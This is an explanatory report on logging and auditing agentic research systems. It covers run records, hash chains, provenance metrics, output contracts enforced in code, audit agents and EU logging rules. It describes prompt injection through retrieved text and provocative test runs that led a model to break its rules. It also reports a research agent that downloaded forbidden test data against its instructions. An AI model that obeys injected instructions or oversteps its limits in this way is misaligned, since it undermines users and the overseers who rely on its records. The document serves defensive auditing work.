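| Harness decisions | An answer the harness forced at the step limit looks like one the model chose to give. |

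A run record must include the search results the model didn't use, because they show what information was available to it. In the PayPal case, the model opened none of its 18 search results. If the record kept only the cited article, an auditor couldn't tell whether the same list included a newer one.

Harness decisions are easy to overlook because no tool call corresponds to them. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that runs data analyses over many rounds. When the main model's context gets too long, the harness replaces the earlier turns with a summary written by a model. A record of the original results alone would therefore misrepresent the main model's later inputs. The safest rule is to store the exact input and output of every model call, as well as every tool call.

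Even a run record with all of this still has gaps. If a model provider runs the web search on its own servers, the customer's harness may receive only the answer and its citations. A sub-agent's searches are also missing unless its own harness records them. No run record can contain what the model learned in training, so readers can't use it to tell whether a fact in the answer came from memory.

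An outsider also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the record. A common technique is to compute a fingerprint, or hash, of each entry $e_t$ together with the fingerprint before it:

$$h_t=H(h_{t-1},e_t)$$

If someone later changes step 3, the fingerprints from step 3 onward no longer match. But the operator could recompute them all, so someone else has to hold a copy of the last fingerprint. This protects the record from later changes but doesn't show that it was complete or accurate to begin with. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found that few reported any protection of this kind.

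### Why a second run can't replace the record

A second run of the same question may take different steps from the first. The sources may also have changed. For example, a website may have replaced its page, or the payments database may now include a late invoice.

Answers vary even when the evidence stays the same. In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) gave three models the same selected facts for 30 questions and ran each question three times per model, at a low temperature to make the choice of tokens less random. In 16 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the three runs still didn't all get the same verdict from the automatic checks. The company behind a hosted model can also change or withdraw it, so Ahn and Kim describe their results as a dated snapshot.

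A replay from the record is more informative than a fresh run. The harness gives the model the stored observations instead of calling the tools, so new search results can't affect the replay. An auditor can also rerun the steps that involve no language model. For example, the stored payment query should return the same two rows when run on a copy of the database from the same day.

### Instructions in retrieved text

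Retrieved text can change a run even if it isn't evidence for anything. A web page or document may contain instructions addressed to a language model, which is known as prompt injection. The model may follow them because its context holds the user's request and the retrieved text in one sequence of tokens. The effect may appear several steps later, for example as a tool call that there was no reason to make given the user's question.

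Claim-level links would miss this, because the instruction supports no sentence in the answer. An auditor has to start from the odd call and work backward. If the call contains a name or address that occurs in one earlier observation and nowhere in the user's request, that observation is the likely origin. The match is only a clue, but the auditor can test it by replaying the run from that point several times with the passage and several times without it.

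Some systems label text from untrusted sources and carry the label over to anything derived from it. This works well when code copies data from one place to another, but it's harder with a language model, because anything the model writes after reading an untrusted page might depend on that page. A cautious system would soon label the whole run as untrusted, and an auditor would learn very little from that label.

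### Four measures of auditability

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures for comparing records. **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims that have a complete path back to a source:

$$\text{PCov}=\frac{\text{claims with a complete path}}{\text{all claims}}$$

**Provenance soundness** is essentially citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims. A citation of source $s$ for claim $c$ counts if its entailment score, $v(c,s)$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

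$$\text{PSnd}=\frac{\text{citations with }v(c,s)>\tau}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose the supplier answer came with the following links, one of which is wrong.

| Claim | Cited observation | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A 2025 notice names Norvik Group | Notices 1–10 | Yes |
| A 2025 notice names Calder Holdings | Notices 1–10 | No, the name is in notices 11–14 |
| Norvik Group owns Arden Hoses | Ownership result | Yes |
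| Calder Holdings owns Brightcell | Ownership result | Yes |
| The company paid Arden Hoses €240,000 in 2025 | Payment result | Yes |
| The company paid Brightcell €85,500 in 2025 | Payment result | Yes |
| No other supplier belongs to a named firm | None | – |

Six of the seven claims link to a stored observation, so coverage is $6/7\approx0.86$. Five of the six citations support their claims, so soundness is $5/6\approx0.83$. Correcting the link for Calder Holdings would raise soundness to 1.

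The last claim in the table is only implied. The manager asked which suppliers belong to the named firms, so a list of two suggests there are no others. If the person or program that splits the answer into claims overlooks this one, coverage rises to 1 although the record is no better. Adding a citation wouldn't fix the problem, because the ownership graph may lack an entry for Pellam Ltd.

Soundness also depends on how the answer is divided into claims. Suppose "We paid €85,500 to Brightcell, which belongs to Calder Holdings" counts as one claim with two citations. The payment result supports the first half and the ownership result supports the second, but neither implies the whole sentence, so the formula gives 0 out of 2 even though the two results together support the claim. Multi-hop answers contain many sentences like this, so anyone using the measure should first split them into single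 facts or score the cited sources together.

**Contradiction transparency** is the share of source conflicts that the system reports. If a recall notice said Norvik had sold Arden Hoses, but the ownership graph still listed Arden as a subsidiary, that would be one conflict, and the score would be 1 if the answer mentioned it and 0 if it didn't. The measure covers only sources the agent retrieved, so an agent can avoid conflicts by searching less.

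**Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim, given the claim, its path and the cited sources. Rasheed and colleagues also suggest an automatic substitute, which counts the steps and sources in the path. Time alone is a poor measure because a reviewer can be fast by approving everything, so it needs to be paired with a count of the errors the reviewer finds.

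Under one definition, a system is auditable if checking a claim takes much less effort than generating it. This standard is odd because agents now generate reports in minutes, and generating them faster would make the same record less auditable. It would be better to compare the effort of checking a claim with the effort of doing the research by hand.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with a constructed example and don't apply them to a working system. In the example, a system without explicit links has one valid citation out of four, for a soundness of 0.25, while one with links gets full marks. To answer the objection that provenance graphs use too many resources, they cite studies in which graphs made agents more accurate or reduced the resources they used. Those studies concern graphs that help an agent do its task, so they provide little evidence about the resources an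 audit needs. Automatic checks may take only milliseconds per claim, as Rasheed and colleagues expect, but a fast entailment model can perform close to chance on long passages.

### Rules enforced by code

Restricting what the system can produce can make its output easier to check. Ahn and Kim built an agent that writes investment briefings about large Korean companies from 113 approved facts, each tied to a registered source. Code identifies the company in the question, selects the facts and plans the answer. A language model writes only the text. Code then checks the text against an output contract, a set of rules about sources, structure and forbidden content. If the text fails, the system uses a template for the answer instead.

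The record has an entry for every stage. It includes the company the code identified, whether each source was live or a stored substitute, the facts selected, and the result of each check. Readers get the answer with links to sources, and only reviewers see the record.

Ahn and Kim tested whether code was necessary by giving Claude Sonnet 4 the same rules only as instructions. In 120 runs, 30 answers broke a rule by recommending an investment or revealing internal data. With the contract in code, none did. All 30 violations came from the 30 runs designed to provoke them, so instructions were enough for ordinary questions. A separate filter also stopped every violation, but it refused 4 harmless requests and blocked 28 of the 30 provocative ones outright, while the contract system answered all 120.

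In another test with three models, all 270 runs passed the checks that code enforced, including the check that a complete record existed, but only 198 passed every check. Code didn't enforce references to the facts it had selected, and the text lacked them in 18 runs. The study didn't examine whether the approved facts were correct.

This system is easy to audit largely because the model makes none of the five decisions in agentic retrieval. Code chooses the evidence, so there is no search strategy to reconstruct. A developer who wants the model to follow up on unexpected results can't approve every fact in advance, but some of the rules still apply. A harness could require every sentence in the supplier answer to cite a stored observation, and reject the answer if any sentence doesn't.

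### Agents that audit the record

In Queen and colleagues' system, a research agent chooses its own steps and a second agent audits what it did. After each query, the system saves a checkpoint containing the models' conversations, the results so far and the settings. It keeps the code, data and figures under version control, labeled by round and query, so a reviewer can go back to any point. In its usual configuration, the audit agent can search and read these files but has no tools for editing them or opening web pages. It can also run shell commands, which can normally change files, so whether the files are protected depends on how the system restricts those commands.

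To test the auditor, the researchers took 50 claims from the agent's report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a result or removing a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the record and 0.268 when it didn't. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the auditor without the record evidently missed most of the altered claims.

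The same auditor did worse on the records of two other research systems, even when they contained the evidence it needed. In one, the researchers had changed a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six audits caught the change. The relevant summary only pointed to another file with the true value. In the other, all three audits missed a deleted warning about reusing the validation data, because the evidence was scattered across several experiments. An auditor can therefore miss errors in a complete record if it is badly organized. The altered claims differed between systems, but the gap in performance remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

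These scores measure whether a report matches its record, not whether the research was right, since an agent can accurately report the result of a bad analysis. In a study of immune cells, the agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which made one round biologically meaningless. An audit found the grouping, but recognizing it as a mistake takes some knowledge of biology.

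Queen and colleagues also inserted misstatements into a paper describing an earlier run and gave eight human reviewers one hour to find errors in it. Four reviewers had the paper and the code. The other four also had the checkpoints and the audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
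| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The paper describes this as 14 times as many errors. That ratio is very uncertain, because the four people in the first group found only one inserted error between them. Only the second group had an AI assistant, so the study can't separate the value of the record from the value of the assistant. A third group with an assistant and only the code would have helped. Even so, a difference this large suggests that the usefulness of an hour of checking can depend heavily on the tools available.

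The audit agent can be wrong too. It reported a numerical error to one reviewer, then withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper. An audit agent also reads whatever the first agent retrieved, including any hidden instructions. That is a good reason not to give it tools that can change anything.

The best evidence for this design is probably a mistake that nobody had planted. An audit found that the research agent had downloaded the test data for a protein-prediction task, against its instructions. The record showed in which round this happened. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, tightened the restrictions and continued without discarding the earlier work.

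### What developers and deployers have to log

Several parties share the work of keeping a record. The agent's developer has to build the logging, because only the developer can make the harness capture prompts, tool calls, results and forced stops. The developer also needs to give users a way to see what the agent did for them. The deployer, the organization that uses the agent, decides which records to keep for its own purposes, protects them from tampering and monitors them for signs of trouble. When several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration has to keep their records connected.

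The European Union's AI Act requires some logging, but only for high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk systems. An agent that searches job applications and ranks the candidates would probably qualify, but the supplier agent probably would not.

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article specifies minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". It doesn't mention reasoning traces, full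 search results or links between claims and evidence, so a company could plausibly comply without recording enough detail to reconstruct an agent's answer.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of system events are insufficient even for compliance when people and AI work together. Serious failures often come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which such logs don't capture. For example, a log may show that a recruiter approved the agent's ranking but not whether the recruiter looked at the evidence. Article 12 is broadly worded, and regulators may not share this interpretation.

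As of December 2026, none of these logging duties applies. They were due to start in August, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. Providers will then have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

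### Storage, privacy and confidentiality

Storage cost is rarely a good reason to record less. The NVIDIA agent that searched business documents read about 764,000 tokens per query, or roughly 3 megabytes at four bytes per token. A million queries would fill 3 terabytes, which would cost about $60 a month at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month. The tokens for a single query cost about $6 at list price. Most of this text also repeats from one model call to the next, so a program can store it once and refer back to it.

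Privacy is a more serious objection, because a full record contains the user's questions and everything the agent retrieved, which may include salaries, medical notes or contracts. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) treat audit records as part of the lasting state that an agent's operators have to govern. They warn that private data can leak between users and that deletion requests may miss some copies. If an employee's file appeared in 200 runs, deleting it from the personnel database leaves 200 copies in the run records.

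A developer can store a hash and a reference to the document instead of the text. An auditor who has the document can then confirm that it is the version the agent retrieved. But if the company has deleted the document, the auditor can't recover it from the hash to check the claim. Hashes also protect short values poorly. Unless the system mixes in a secret key, someone can discover a salary by hashing every plausible amount and seeing which one matches.

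Confidentiality creates a similar problem with outside auditors. A company may be willing to show that it paid Brightcell €85,500 but not to open its whole payments database. Claim-level links make this easier, because the company can release only the rows behind one sentence. But an auditor can't tell from selected rows whether the search was complete or whether other text influenced the run. To check that, the auditor needs the whole record, perhaps on the company's premises and with no right to take copies.

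How much of a run to record should therefore depend on what people do with the answer. For a question about opening hours, the cited passage and a short log are probably enough. If an agent's answer helps decide who gets a job or a loan, the person affected may challenge it months later. A record of only the cited passages can't show what the agent found and ignored.
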